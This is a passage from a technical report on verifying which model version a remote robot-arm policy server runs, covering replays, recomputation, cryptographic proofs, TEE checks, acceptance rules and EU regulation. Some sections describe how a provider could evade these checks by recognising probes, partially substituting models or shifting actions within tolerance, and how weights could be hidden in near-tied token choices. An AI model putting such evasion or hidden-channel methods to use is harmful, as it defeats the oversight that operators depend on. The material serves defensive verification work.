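Nobody has tried AgentProv on a robot. It would suit a remote planner that works by calling tools, like the Google model that chose Spot's actions in the hackathon demonstration. An operator could offer the planner two equivalent tools, such as pick_up and grasp_object, and record which one it calls more often. This might reveal that the planner has been replaced, without the robot having to move. The test would not show how well the new planner performs the robot's task, and it would not work for a VLA that returns only joint angles.

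### Replaying stored observations

The same idea could be applied to the example arm, though nobody has published a test of this. While approving version 7, the engineers would save 200 observations, each with its images, joint angles and instruction, along with the action chunk that version 7 returned for each. Later they would resend the observations, without moving the arm, and compare the new chunks with the saved ones. At one request a second this would take less than four minutes, so it could run before every shift.

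Because many VLAs start from random numbers, the same observation can produce slightly different chunks. If the server lets the client supply the starting numbers, the engineers can save those too and send them again. The same version should then return almost the same 350 numbers. Any remaining difference would come from rounding. To measure it, the engineers first replay the observations through the approved version on different days and on each type of GPU the provider uses. If the largest difference they see is 0.002 radians, they might set the alarm at 0.005 radians, about 0.3 degrees.

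A single observation would be enough to detect the scaling mix-up from the first section, because the shoulder's first angle would be wrong by 0.30 radians, 60 times the alarm limit. A text test, by contrast, needs many samples to detect a change.

The result is also in radians, so an engineer can judge how far off the arm would have been, whereas a p-value shows only that a difference is unlikely to be chance. If the provider moved to 8-bit weights and no joint angle changed by more than 0.005 radians, the test would not raise an alarm. That might be acceptable, but small errors can add up over many chunks, and a replay would miss this because the arm's movement doesn't affect the next image.

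Rounding may be harder to allow for in VLAs that choose each movement from a fixed list of values, as language models choose tokens. When two values are nearly tied, a tiny difference in rounding could change which one the model chooses. If the server doesn't accept starting numbers, the engineers have to request perhaps 20 chunks for each observation and compare the two sets statistically.

The replay covers only the situations in the saved observations, so the engineers should include rare and dangerous scenes, such as a hand on the table, a knife, or a mug at the very edge, as well as ordinary ones.

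### Counting successes

Many teams would rather count how often the robot completes its task, since success is what they care about. This takes far more trials than most people expect. Suppose the approved version succeeds in 90% of attempts and the new one in 80%. The usual formula for the number of trials with each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power. With success rates of 0.90 and 0.80:

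n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.10² = 7.84 × 25 = 196

The engineers need about 196 trials with each version. If a trial takes a minute, including putting the mug back, testing each version takes over three hours, and the test will still miss the drop one time in five. Detecting a drop from 90% to 85% takes about 682 trials per version. Robot studies often use 20 attempts, which is enough to notice that a robot has stopped working but not that it has become somewhat worse.

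Success rates also miss some important changes. An arm might put the mug on the shelf as often as before but swing closer to the person next to it. But trials on the real arm show the consequences of a change, which replayed observations can't. It seems sensible to run replays every day and save physical trials for new versions and for replays that fail.

### How a provider can evade the test

A dishonest provider can try to recognise the probes and send only those to the right model. Public benchmark questions are easy to recognise. Replayed observations are too, because the provider can store digests of past images and look for repeats. It might also notice that the joint angles in a replay don't follow from the last action chunk it sent.

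The operator can use each saved observation only once, so 1,000 of them would last 200 days at five a day. This works only if the provider hasn't seen them before. When the operator has a copy of the weights, the engineers can produce the reference chunks on their own machine and keep the observations secret. With a closed model, the reference chunks came from the provider, which could have kept every observation along with the chunk it returned.

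Wang and colleagues tested AgentProv by training a small model to copy a larger one's tool choices on 48 probes. The small model passed on those probes but failed on 12 new ones, so the researchers recommend keeping some probes private and replacing them regularly. Hidden instructions to imitate the larger model's choices were not enough to pass the test.

Partial substitution was more successful at evading detection. When GPT-4o mini stood in for GPT-4o, AgentProv missed the substitution if the genuine model answered at least half of the requests. With a newer pair of models, the genuine one had to answer only 40%. Wang and colleagues argue that having to run the genuine model this often limits how much a provider can save by cheating. That is little reassurance for a robot's operator, because an arm that gets every second chunk from the wrong model is hardly running the approved version.

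Replays with fixed starting numbers cope better with partial substitution, because a single wrong chunk is enough to raise the alarm. If a share q of requests goes to the wrong model at random, the chance that at least one of n replays does so is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Anthropic's 2025 routing error initially sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers. At that rate, 200 replays would have an 80% chance of including at least one misrouted request if each were routed independently. But Anthropic's routing was sticky, so most of one customer's 200 replays would have gone to the same servers. An operator with 40 robot arms should therefore send some replays through each arm's own connection.

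Even if the provider answers the probes honestly, the result applies only to those probes. If the provider installs version 8 five minutes after the morning test, the arm will execute version 8's actions until the next test. Checking the chunk that the arm is about to execute requires rerunning the live request that produced it, which is a form of recomputation.

### Accidental and unannounced changes

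Most of these weaknesses matter less when nobody is trying to hide the change. An engineer who loads the wrong statistics file or updates the serving software isn't looking for probes, and the change usually affects every request. A simple daily replay therefore has a good chance of revealing the change, which the version field in a response might not show.

This kind of monitoring doesn't require the developer's weights either. Gao and colleagues note that a service's earlier answers can serve as the reference. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the problem the same way, from the position of an ordinary user who wants to know whether the model has changed since they started using it. The operator only has to collect the reference answers while the approved version is still running, because nobody outside the provider can query that version once it has been replaced.

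When a service returns log-probabilities, monitoring can be very cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that sends a one-token prompt and checks the log-probabilities of a one-token answer. The method uses simple statistics to allow for the noise that Cai and colleagues observed, and it detected changes as small as one step of further training. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large language-model router, returned log-probabilities. A policy server that returns only motor actions provides no equivalent data, though replays with fixed starting numbers might be similarly sensitive.

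A failed test does not prove that the provider substituted the model, as Wang and colleagues stress about their own method. For the example arm, the pattern of differences may help find the cause. If the same joint's values are shifted or stretched in every chunk, the scaling statistics are the likely cause. Tiny differences in all the numbers suggest a new GPU type or lower precision. If 197 chunks match and three are completely different, the engineers should ask the provider about its routing.

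## Checking responses by recomputation or cryptographic proof

Probes check only the model's responses to the test requests. To check a chunk that the example arm executed, an auditor can rerun the same request on the approved version and compare the results. Alternatively, the provider can supply a mathematical proof that the approved weights produced the chunk.

### Rerunning a logged request

For each chunk, the robot logs the observation, the random starting numbers and the 350 numbers it received. Later, an auditor gives the same observation and starting numbers to a trusted copy of version 7 and compares the new chunk with the logged one. Unlike a replay of saved observations, this check covers requests the robot made while working. The provider can't recognise a test request, because the auditor picks from these ordinary requests and the provider can't know in advance which ones.

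The robot should choose the starting numbers. If the provider chose them, it could try many and keep the ones that gave the chunk it wanted, and the recomputation would still match. The robot could send a seed, a short number from which a program generates all the starting numbers. But different devices may generate different numbers from the same seed, so sending the starting numbers themselves, which take a few kilobytes, is safer.

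### Why honest machines disagree

An honest provider's chunk may still differ slightly from the auditor's because, as with text models, the order of additions affects the rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, because it rounds each sum back to 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

On a server, the order of arithmetic operations depends on the type of GPU, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the server processes together). *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a language model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, even with random sampling turned off.

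If the provider turns on a setting like the one Shiina and colleagues used, which removes the effect of batch size, an auditor with the same software and type of GPU can require identical numbers. Otherwise the auditor has to allow a tolerance.

### Calibrating the tolerance

The auditor can set the tolerance the same way as the alarm limit for replays, from the normal differences between acceptable systems. The auditor then makes deliberate changes, such as lowering the numerical precision, to see which ones produce differences larger than the tolerance.

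Karvonen and colleagues did this for text with a method called Token-DiFR. A language model gives each possible token a score. The server adds random noise and picks the token with the highest total:

total = score + temperature × noise

An auditor who knows the seed can compute the same noise. Suppose a planner's server chose "floor", but the auditor's totals are 7.32 for "shelf" and 7.31 for "floor". Rounding could explain that gap of 0.01, but not a gap of 3.22, which is what the auditor would find if the total for "floor" were 4.1. Token-DiFR averages these gaps over many tokens and caps the largest ones.

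When servers ran the model as claimed, over 98% of tokens matched the recomputed tokens exactly. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory of earlier tokens at 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

Accepting more kinds of hardware made the test less sensitive. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard test could reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 with matching hardware, but not when the researchers accepted two types of GPU. Hugging Face's serving program also differed from vLLM by about as much as the 8-bit memory did, so the researchers excluded it from their main results. A robot's operator would also have to decide whether to accept a different serving program, and could base that decision on whether the arm still passes its trials with it.

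*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares values from inside the model. Once every 32 tokens, the provider saves the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, which takes 258 bytes, and the auditor recomputes them. The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. One of its rules is to reject a response if more than 38 of the 128 recomputed values differ from the saved ones in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size.

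| What changed | Values with a different exponent, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| GPU type or attention software only | at most 28 |
| hidden system prompt added | at least 67 |
| different model | at least 125 |

The gap between honest and altered runs is wide, but Ong and colleagues say that 8-bit inference and slight fine-tuning are harder to detect.

TOPLOC also has a loophole, because the saved values show only that the right model processed the text, not that the model generated it. A provider can generate the answer with a small model and then run the large model once over the finished text, which is faster than generating the answer with the large model. The loophole doesn't affect an auditor who recomputes motor actions, because the auditor compares the response itself.

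Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, also compares internal values, in compressed form. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens, because these values contain more information than the choice of a token. The same may be true of joint angles, though this is untested.

### What a cheat can hide inside the tolerance

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an attacker could do without exceeding the tolerance. The attacker controls a server and sends out the model's weights hidden in ordinary answers. When two tokens nearly tie, either will pass the check, so the attacker can use the choice between them to send a hidden bit. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited the attacker to less than 0.5% of the information that could otherwise be hidden. In the paper's example, stealing a one-terabyte model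 would take over 200 days instead of about one.

An attacker could also use the tolerance to shift the example arm's movements in one direction. If the limit is 0.005 radians, the attacker can add 0.004 to every shoulder angle, which moves the gripper about 3 millimetres at a reach of 0.8 metres. If the arm used relative actions, the errors would add up over the 50 actions to 0.2 radians, or 11 degrees, in one second. An auditor of such an arm should therefore also compare where each chunk ends. A constant offset should show up in the average error over thousands of chunks, since ordinary rounding errors mostly cancel out.

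### Auditing at random

An auditor who cannot recheck every response can check a random sample. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a language model whose developers did this during training because much of the work ran on computers they didn't control. They used TOPLOC for the checks, which took as little as a hundredth of the time needed to generate the responses. The computers' owners received rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work, and didn't know which batches the developers would check.

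The chance of catching a provider follows the formula for replays, with one addition: d, the probability that an audit of a substituted response detects it. If the provider substitutes a fraction q of responses at random, n audits detect at least one with probability:

1 − (1 − qd)ⁿ

With q = 1%, d = 1 and n = 300, the chance of detecting at least one substitution is about 95%. If the tolerance is so wide that audits miss half of the substitutions they check (d = 0.5), the chance falls to 78%, and the auditor needs about 600 audits to get back to 95%.

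The example arm executes 28,800 chunks in an eight-hour shift, so if 1% were substituted, it would execute 288 substituted chunks. Random audits would probably reveal the substitution, but only after the arm had moved. They are also poor at finding a rare attack. If the provider altered one chunk in the shift, 300 audits would have only about a 1% chance of including it.

Recomputing every chunk would detect any change that exceeded the tolerance, and this may be practical for a VLA. Pohland and colleagues measured 60 milliseconds per chunk on a cloud GPU. At that speed, rechecking a whole shift would take 29 minutes, so one trusted GPU could cover about 16 arms. However, the check would come too late to protect the arm unless the trusted machine were close enough to recompute each chunk before the arm needed it. An operator with such a machine could use it to control the arm instead of the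 remote server.

### Who can recompute

Recomputation requires the model's weights, so it suits operators who rent a server for an open model such as π0.5, and auditors with a licensed copy. Karvonen and colleagues say that customers cannot use their methods on closed models, though the provider can check its own servers. Rinberg and colleagues propose that providers run this check on a separate, isolated machine. If an intruder overwrote the weights on the serving machines, the isolated machine would still have the originals and would flag the difference. The customer would have to trust the provider to report any difference.

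The provider also has to accept the client's seed or starting numbers for normal requests. Without a shared seed, a client can still check a language model by turning random sampling off, but a dishonest provider could use the right model for those requests and a different one for the rest. A robotics service that accepted starting numbers only in a test mode would have the same weakness.

### Proofs of the computation

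A zero-knowledge proof would let a customer check a closed model without seeing its weights. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model and computes a proof that the response follows from those weights and the customer's request. The customer needs only the commitment, the request and the response to check the proof. The proof system turns the model's calculation into a large set of equations and tests random combinations of them, so a false result has a negligible chance of passing.

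The research has advanced quickly. Anthropic published FlashProve, an open-source prototype, on 2 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve needs about nine seconds of GPU time. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes another system from November 2026. The older zkLLM figures below come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which also proposes the faster method in the last row.

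| System | Model | What a proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | one run of the model | 388 s | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | a request of 1,024 tokens | about 9 s each, in batches of 24 | 17 s |
| Sampled trace | Llama-2-7B | random parts of one run | about 6 ms | 12 ms |

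None of the first three is fast enough for the arm, whose chunk lasts one second. FlashProve's nine seconds is also an average, so if the 24 requests in a batch finish together, the first proof arrives after nearly four minutes.

A VLA does less work per request than these tests involved, so its proofs should be quicker. Solberg reports that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself. At that ratio, a chunk that takes 60 milliseconds to generate would take 2.5 to 3 seconds to prove. This estimate is optimistic because fixed overhead takes up a larger share of small requests, and the robot would still have to check the proof. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a higher overhead for FlashProve, at 72 to 94 times per GPU. For now, proofs could support later audits but are too slow to inform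 a decision about the next chunk.

Sable and FlashProve also prove the computation of an integer version of the model, because ordinary GPU rounding varies too much for an exact proof. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the 16-bit model on the most likely token at only 86.3% of positions. The integer version would be a new model version, which the provider would have to serve and the engineers would have to test on the arm.

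Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, and the example arm would request that many chunks in under six hours. FlashProve hides the weights, but it handles at most 1,024 tokens, works only with mixture-of-experts models and does not support random sampling. Solberg adds that by default each proof checks only one token. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, reports in *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve.

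### Proving only a sample

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the integer version by proving random samples of the ordinary computation, each within a rounding tolerance. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, k samples detect this with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. The default settings are meant to detect cheating only when σ is at least one half. A provider can therefore skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, in every response. Lowering this threshold to one tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation, and a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights already took 450 seconds.

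Song chose the default to detect a provider that uses a cheaper model for a whole response. That default would be far too loose for a robot arm, because an attacker needs to change only a few of the 350 numbers.

The sampled trace in the table's last row is the only method that might finish within one second. The server commits to all the model's intermediate values in a Merkle tree. It then reveals the values along a few random paths from the output back to the input, and the client checks that they are consistent. Each proof is about 3.4 megabytes, which would take 0.27 seconds to send at 100 megabits a second. But a few paths can easily miss a change elsewhere in the model, so one valid proof is weak evidence about one chunk. Like random audits, the method works best over many responses.

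### A trusted processor that checks a GPU

In a hybrid approach, a TEE in the main processor checks calculations done by an ordinary GPU. Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and checking a product is much easier than computing it. The usual method is Freivalds' algorithm, in which the TEE checks whether A × B = C by picking a random list of numbers r and comparing A × (B × r) with C × r.

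Suppose A is [1 2; 3 4] and B is [2 0; 1 3], with semicolons separating the rows. The correct product is [4 6; 10 12], but the GPU returns [4 6; 10 13]. With r = (1, 2), the TEE gets (16, 34) from A and B and (16, 36) from the GPU's answer, so it detects the error. With r = (1, 0), both results are (4, 10), and the TEE misses the error. The GPU must therefore be unable to predict r. If each number in r is randomly 0 or 1, a wrong product passes at most half the time. The TEE can repeat the test with a new r each time, and the chance that a wrong product passes ten tests is below one in a thousand. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, one test takes about 50 million multiplications, while computing the product in the usual way takes 69 billion.

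In *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied this to language models with 3 to 14 billion weights. In earlier hybrids, the TEE did some steps itself, so large amounts of data had to move between it and the GPU. Their system, VeriAttn, leaves most of the attention calculation on the GPU and has the TEE check it. With prompts of 6,000 tokens, VeriAttn produced the first token 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as the earlier approach. zkLLM was about a hundred times slower than VeriAttn.

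The gain would probably be smaller for a VLA, because its inputs are much shorter and the amount of data that earlier hybrids move grows with the square of the input length. These comparisons also don't show how much time the checks would add to an action chunk.

This approach could still suit a factory because it works with any GPU. The TEE can finish its checks before the response leaves the server, so the arm would not have to move before the checks are done. The robot still has to verify the TEE's attestation, and a stolen attestation key would defeat this approach, just as it would defeat full attested serving.

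### No tests on action models

No published work appears to test recomputation, proofs or TEE-checked GPUs on a model that outputs robot actions. The word "verifier" can be misleading here, because the roughly 150 works surveyed in *No Free Checker* (2026) mostly concern programs that judge whether a robot's actions are good, not which model produced them.

The closest work is on identifying a model's owner. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) covers the case where developers suspect that someone has reused their VLA, and notes that different policies may behave similarly. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) describes a watermark that hides a pattern of four slow tones in up to five action chunks per task attempt. The owner can later detect the pattern with a secret key. The researchers tested the watermark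 in simulation on π0.5 and another action model, LingBot-VA.

A watermark could help an operator notice that a reseller had swapped the model, if the owner agreed to check the recorded motion. It would not identify the version, because a provider with the key can put the same watermark on versions 7 and 8.

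## Deciding whether the robot may act, and keeping the record

The checks produce separate results, but the robot has to make one decision about whether to execute each chunk. The rule below would suit the example arm if its policy server ran in a TEE and signed its responses. Nobody has tested the rule on a robot. The nearest published design is Wang and Tian's client for language-model relays, which makes a similar decision about each answer.

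### The acceptance rule

```
at the start of each session:
    require: the server's key is on the list of known keys
    require: the attestation is valid and contains a fresh nonce
    require: the measurement is on the approved list
    session_key = the signing key named in the attestation

for each response r to a saved request q:
    accept r only if
        the signature on r is valid under session_key
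        r names this robot and the expected units
        r.nonce = q.nonce, and q is still open
        r.observation_digest = digest of the observation saved in q
        less than 1 second has passed since q's images
        r.version is approved for q's task on this robot
        all 50 actions are within the local speed and position limits
    if accepted: close q and queue the actions, in one step
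    otherwise:   discard r and handle the failure
```

A missing field counts as a failed check. The arm compares the response with its own saved copy of the request. If it instead used a copy returned with the response, a relay could send an old request with its old answer, and the two would match.

Closing the request and queuing the actions have to happen in one step. Otherwise, if two copies of a chunk arrive at the same moment, the request could still be open when each is checked. Wang and Tian require the same of their client. If their client loses its record of open requests, for example in a restart, it has to start afresh, because a stored response doesn't show whether the client has already used it.

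Each approval covers a specific version and task, because engineers may have tested version 7 with mugs but never with knives. Within the rule, only the speed and position limits can stop a dangerous movement generated by the approved version itself.

If the provider offers no attestation or signatures, the operator has to leave those lines out and should probably give the model less authority. Wang and Tian, for example, hold back irreversible actions until the client has confirmed the whole answer. Similarly, a robot might act on an unverified plan to turn its camera, but not on one to cut or pour.

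### The 500-millisecond budget

The next chunk has to be ready when the current one ends. If the arm takes its images and sends the request halfway through the current chunk, after 25 actions, the network transfer, inference and checks must together take no more than 500 milliseconds.

| Step | Fast model | Slow model |
|---|---|---|
| Sending two uncompressed images at 100 megabits a second | 24 ms | 24 ms |
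| Network delay, both directions | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Inference | 60 ms | 396 ms |
| Extra time for the TEE | 7–23 ms | 44–152 ms |
| Computing the observation digest on both machines | about 2 ms | about 2 ms |
| Signing and checking the signature | 3 ms | 3 ms |
| Total | 116–132 ms | 489–597 ms |

Pohland and colleagues measured the fast model's inference time on a cloud GPU. The slow model is the slowest of the four that Jung and colleagues ran on a nearby server. The TEE figures use the rough estimate of 11 to 38% for both models.

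Signatures and digests use about 1% of the budget. The slow model may still miss the deadline, mainly because its inference alone takes nearly 400 milliseconds.

The arm could gain time by sending its request earlier, but its images would then be older when it acts on them. Jung and colleagues call this staleness:

s = time of execution − time of image capture

If the arm sends the request halfway through the current chunk, the first new action is 0.5 seconds stale when it starts. The last one starts 0.98 seconds later, so it is 1.48 seconds stale. If the arm sent the request at the start of the current chunk, it would have a full second for the checks, but the two actions would be 1 and 1.98 seconds stale.

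Some robots have less time. Adamopoulos and colleagues give the example of robots that call π0 once every 500 milliseconds. A request sent halfway through that interval leaves 250 milliseconds. The fast model can still finish in that time, but there is no time for a second attempt.

### Each response or each session

Attestation took over a second in Schambach and colleagues' test, so the arm can't request it for every chunk. Instead, the arm can check the attestation once per session, which lasts as long as it uses the same encrypted connection and server signing key.

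| Check | When | What can change before the next check |
|---|---|---|
| Signature, nonce, observation, age, version, limits | every response | nothing these checks cover |
| Server certificate and attestation | start of each session | weights in memory, revocation of a certificate |
| Replay of saved observations | before each shift | the model's behaviour, if there is no attestation |
| Recomputation of logged chunks | after the shift | the arm has already moved |

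If the provider restarts the server or switches the arm to another machine, the new program has new keys. Wang and Tian show that a replacement program cannot continue the old session, so the arm has to check a new attestation. But changing the weights inside the running program does not force a new session. An arm that starts a new session every hour executes 3,600 chunks between sessions, and the new attestation reveals altered weights only if the server has recomputed the digest from the weights in memory. The arm can open the next session in the background, so frequent sessions need not interrupt its work.

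The provider can change anything between sessions. The arm's next session will reveal new serving software or weights, but not a change to something the digests leave out, such as an unlisted scaling file or a different type of GPU. A replay before the shift may detect those changes. The approved list can also change between sessions, so an arm that was off all weekend needs the current list before it accepts any chunks.

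### When a check fails

The right response depends on which check failed. Trying again makes sense when a chunk is late, because the cause is probably a network problem. But if the model version is unapproved, a retry 100 milliseconds later will most likely fail the same check.

| Failed check | Possible innocent cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Age | network congestion | new request with new images |
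| Signature | a relay reformatted the data | one new request, then the local model |
| Version | the provider installed an update | local model or stop, and an alert |
| Measurement | the provider updated the serving software | no new session until an engineer approves it |
| Speed or position limit | wrong scaling statistics | stop, and an alert |

With the fast model, the arm has about 370 milliseconds of actions left after a failed response, enough time for two more attempts. Each attempt should use new images. Meanwhile, the arm can keep executing the current chunk, which passed its own checks, unless the failure suggests that someone has taken over the server.

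A local model can take over if the robot has a suitable computer. The Jetson Thor in Pohland and colleagues' test generated a chunk in 144 milliseconds, so the arm would have to start the local model no later than 356 milliseconds after the first request. The Orin needed 440 milliseconds, so an arm with one would have to start the local model almost as soon as it sent the request, without waiting to see whether the response was valid.

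The local model must also be an approved version, because an attacker who can block the network can force the arm to use that model at any time. The arm should report how often it uses the local model, since a sudden increase may be the first sign of an attack.

Stopping is the last option, and an abrupt stop can itself be dangerous. If a gripper needs power to hold on, cutting the power makes it drop what it is holding, and a two-legged robot may fall on someone. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires that nothing the machine holds can fall or fly out, and that the loss of a wireless connection does not lead to a hazardous situation. It also requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks".

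The regulation also permits an operational stop, in which the motors stay powered and the machine keeps checking that it is still. This seems better for an arm that is holding something when the robot rejects a chunk.

The arm also needs room to brake. If the gripper is moving at 1 metre per second and decelerates at 5 metres per second squared, it takes 0.2 seconds and 10 centimetres to stop. Software on the arm has to plan this movement without the remote model. The simplest safe path is probably the one the arm has already checked. It can slow down along the path of the last five accepted actions, which cover those 10 centimetres. The software then has to decide whether to brake 100 milliseconds before the arm's queue would be empty, so the deadlines for new attempts and for the local model also move 100 milliseconds earlier.

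The Machinery Regulation lets a machine in automatic mode restart without human intervention only if this creates no hazard. The arm can probably continue after a pause of 200 milliseconds, but after a minute restarting may be unsafe because somebody may have reached in to see what was wrong.

### Blocking or raising an alert

An operator can also let the arm execute a chunk that failed a check, and only log the failure and alert someone. This keeps production running, but the alert arrives after the movement has begun.

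Which is better depends on how often a failed check means real trouble. Let p be the probability that a chunk which failed would cause damage, H the cost of that damage, and S the cost of rejecting a good chunk. Blocking is cheaper on average if:

p × H > (1 − p) × S

Suppose a false rejection costs 20 euros in lost production, and a bad movement breaks equipment worth 5,000 euros. Blocking is then worthwhile if more than 0.4% of failed checks are real. For an inspection service where a wrong reading costs 100 euros, the threshold is 17%, and an alert may be enough. Few operators would want to put a price on an injury, so the calculation is only useful where people stay out of the robot's reach. The cost of a false rejection must also include the risk of stopping, which is higher for a walking robot than for a fixed arm.

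Random false rejections rarely stop the arm, because a second attempt nearly always succeeds. If 0.1% of good chunks fail, two failures in a row would occur on a given arm only about once in 35 shifts. But a fault in the signing software would make every attempt fail, and might stop all forty arms in a factory at once. If each false rejection raised an alert, forty arms would produce over 1,100 false alerts per shift at the same rate, and staff would soon stop reading them.

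It seems sensible to block the robot from acting when an exact check fails, such as a signature, nonce or version check, because a correct system almost never fails these. Statistical tests regularly raise false alarms, so a failed one should lead to a second test or a lower speed, and only rarely to a stop. Engineers can run new checks in alert-only mode for the first few weeks, but they should set an end date in advance.

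### Approving a new version

When version 8 is available, the engineers can first compare its digests with those of version 7 to see which parts changed. They then send the saved observations to both versions. They expect the outputs to differ this time, so they try to explain the largest differences. If the chunk for a mug at the edge of the table now ends 4 centimetres further left, someone should check whether the gripper would still reach the mug.

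The next step is physical trials. Detecting a drop in success from 90% to 80% takes roughly 200 trials with each version, but that many would probably miss rare faults. If version 8 makes a dangerous movement once in 100,000 chunks, one arm has about a 25% chance of making it at least once in a shift. Five arms working five shifts each execute 720,000 chunks, which raises the chance to 99.9%. A staged release can therefore begin with a few arms behind barriers, with someone reviewing every unusual stop, before the other arms switch to version 8.

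During the release, both versions are on the approved list, but each arm should use only one of them for a given task. Two good versions may choose different routes around an obstacle, and an arm that alternated between them every second might hit it. Wang and Tian describe a similar approach to planned replacement, in which the old program finishes its open requests while new requests go to the new one. The old server should stay available until the engineers are confident in version 8, although the provider may retire the old version sooner.

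To withdraw approval, the operator has to remove the version from every arm's list. Wang and Tian point out that a running program keeps its keys until it stops, so taking the old server out of the schedule is not enough. As with revoked certificates, the operator also has to decide what an arm does when it can't download the new list. One compromise is to let each list expire after perhaps 24 hours.

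The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which sets rules for vehicle software updates, contains a useful template for the approval record. For each update, the template lists the purpose, the functions the update may affect, the conditions for installing it, confirmation that it passed verification and validation, and whether the existing test results still cover the vehicle after the change. For a robot, the record should also include the version digest, the approved tasks and the name of the person who approved them.

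### What an accident investigator needs

After an accident, an investigator has to find out what the arm received, why it accepted it and what it then did.

| Record | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Request | images, joint angles, instruction, nonce, starting numbers, time | rerunning the model |
| Response | the 350 numbers, all signed fields and the signature | showing what the server released |
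| Session | certificate, attestation, version of the arm's own software | linking the signing key to the server's software |
| Decision | result of each check, number of the approved list, retries, use of the local model | showing why the arm acted |
| Movement | motor commands, measured joint angles, limits reached, stops | separating a bad chunk from a mechanical fault |
| Staff actions | approvals, changed settings, emergency stops | finding human causes |

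The arm has to save the decision before it starts to move. Otherwise, an emergency stop that cuts the power might erase the record of the most important second. The log should also include rejected chunks, since a series of them before an accident could point to an attack.

Two uncompressed images take up about 300 kilobytes, so a shift produces 8.7 gigabytes per arm, and 250 shifts produce about 2.2 terabytes. Lossless compression would save space, and the restored images would still match the signed digest. An operator could also keep all images for a month, then only those from around stops and failed checks. Keeping every image for years also raises privacy problems, since the images may show workers.

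Someone might edit the log to hide a mistake. To make such edits detectable, the arm can chain the entries together with digests, as AEX does with the pieces of a stream, and send the latest digest to another machine once a minute. If someone later changed an entry covered by a sent digest, the log would no longer match that digest.

The investigator should judge each chunk by the approved list in force when the arm received it. Wang and Tian have the client keep the original authorisation with each record, so later updates don't change the meaning of an old signature. For a closed model, the investigator can rerun the request only if the provider has kept that model version.

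### Whether the law reaches the remote model

Three sets of rules require manufacturers to identify or protect software. They were written as much for cars and connected products as for robots, and each treats a remote model differently.

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring that the model version be identified. A machine must identify the "software installed on it that is necessary for it to operate safely" and make this information easily accessible at all times. It must also collect evidence of legitimate or illegitimate interventions in the software, and of modifications to the installed software or its configuration.

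Read literally, "installed on it" excludes weights on a policy server, so the arm would have to identify its client program and its safety controller but not version 7. Even a model on the arm might not have to be identified if a separate controller enforces the speed limits, because the model would then arguably not be necessary for safe operation.

Other sentences in the same section are broader. Manufacturers must identify and protect software and data that are critical for the machine's compliance, and the section doesn't specify where these are installed. A connection to a remote device must also not lead to a hazardous situation. A manufacturer that relies on the remote model to avoid people would therefore have trouble arguing that it has no responsibility for the model. The courts have yet to settle this. Cristal Standards' *Understand the new Essential Health and Safety Requirements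 under the Machinery Regulation* gives 20 January 2027 as the date the regulation starts to apply.

The regulation's logging duties are also narrower than an investigator would like. The log of interventions and uploaded safety-software versions must cover five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also keep data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year. Both records are only for demonstrating compliance when an authority asks, and neither duty clearly covers the motor actions of an ordinary VLA. The regulation excludes many household appliances that other EU rules cover, probably including robot vacuums.

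The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers products with digital elements. It explicitly includes their remote data processing if the manufacturer designed the remote software, or had it developed on its behalf, and the product would lose one of its functions without that software. If the example arm's manufacturer developed version 7 and sells the arm with access to its server, the server seems to be in scope. The act does not cover cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility, so a robot maker that only calls Gemini Robotics ER would not bring Google's servers into scope.

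Many cases fall between these two. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted Guidance on implementation of Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes the guidance, adopted on 27 July 2026, as non-binding. Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary of the earlier draft, says the deciding factor is who designed and developed the software, not who operates it. Under that reading, renting a cloud GPU doesn't remove the manufacturer's responsibility. A model that the manufacturer fine-tuned from someone else's weights is harder to classify.

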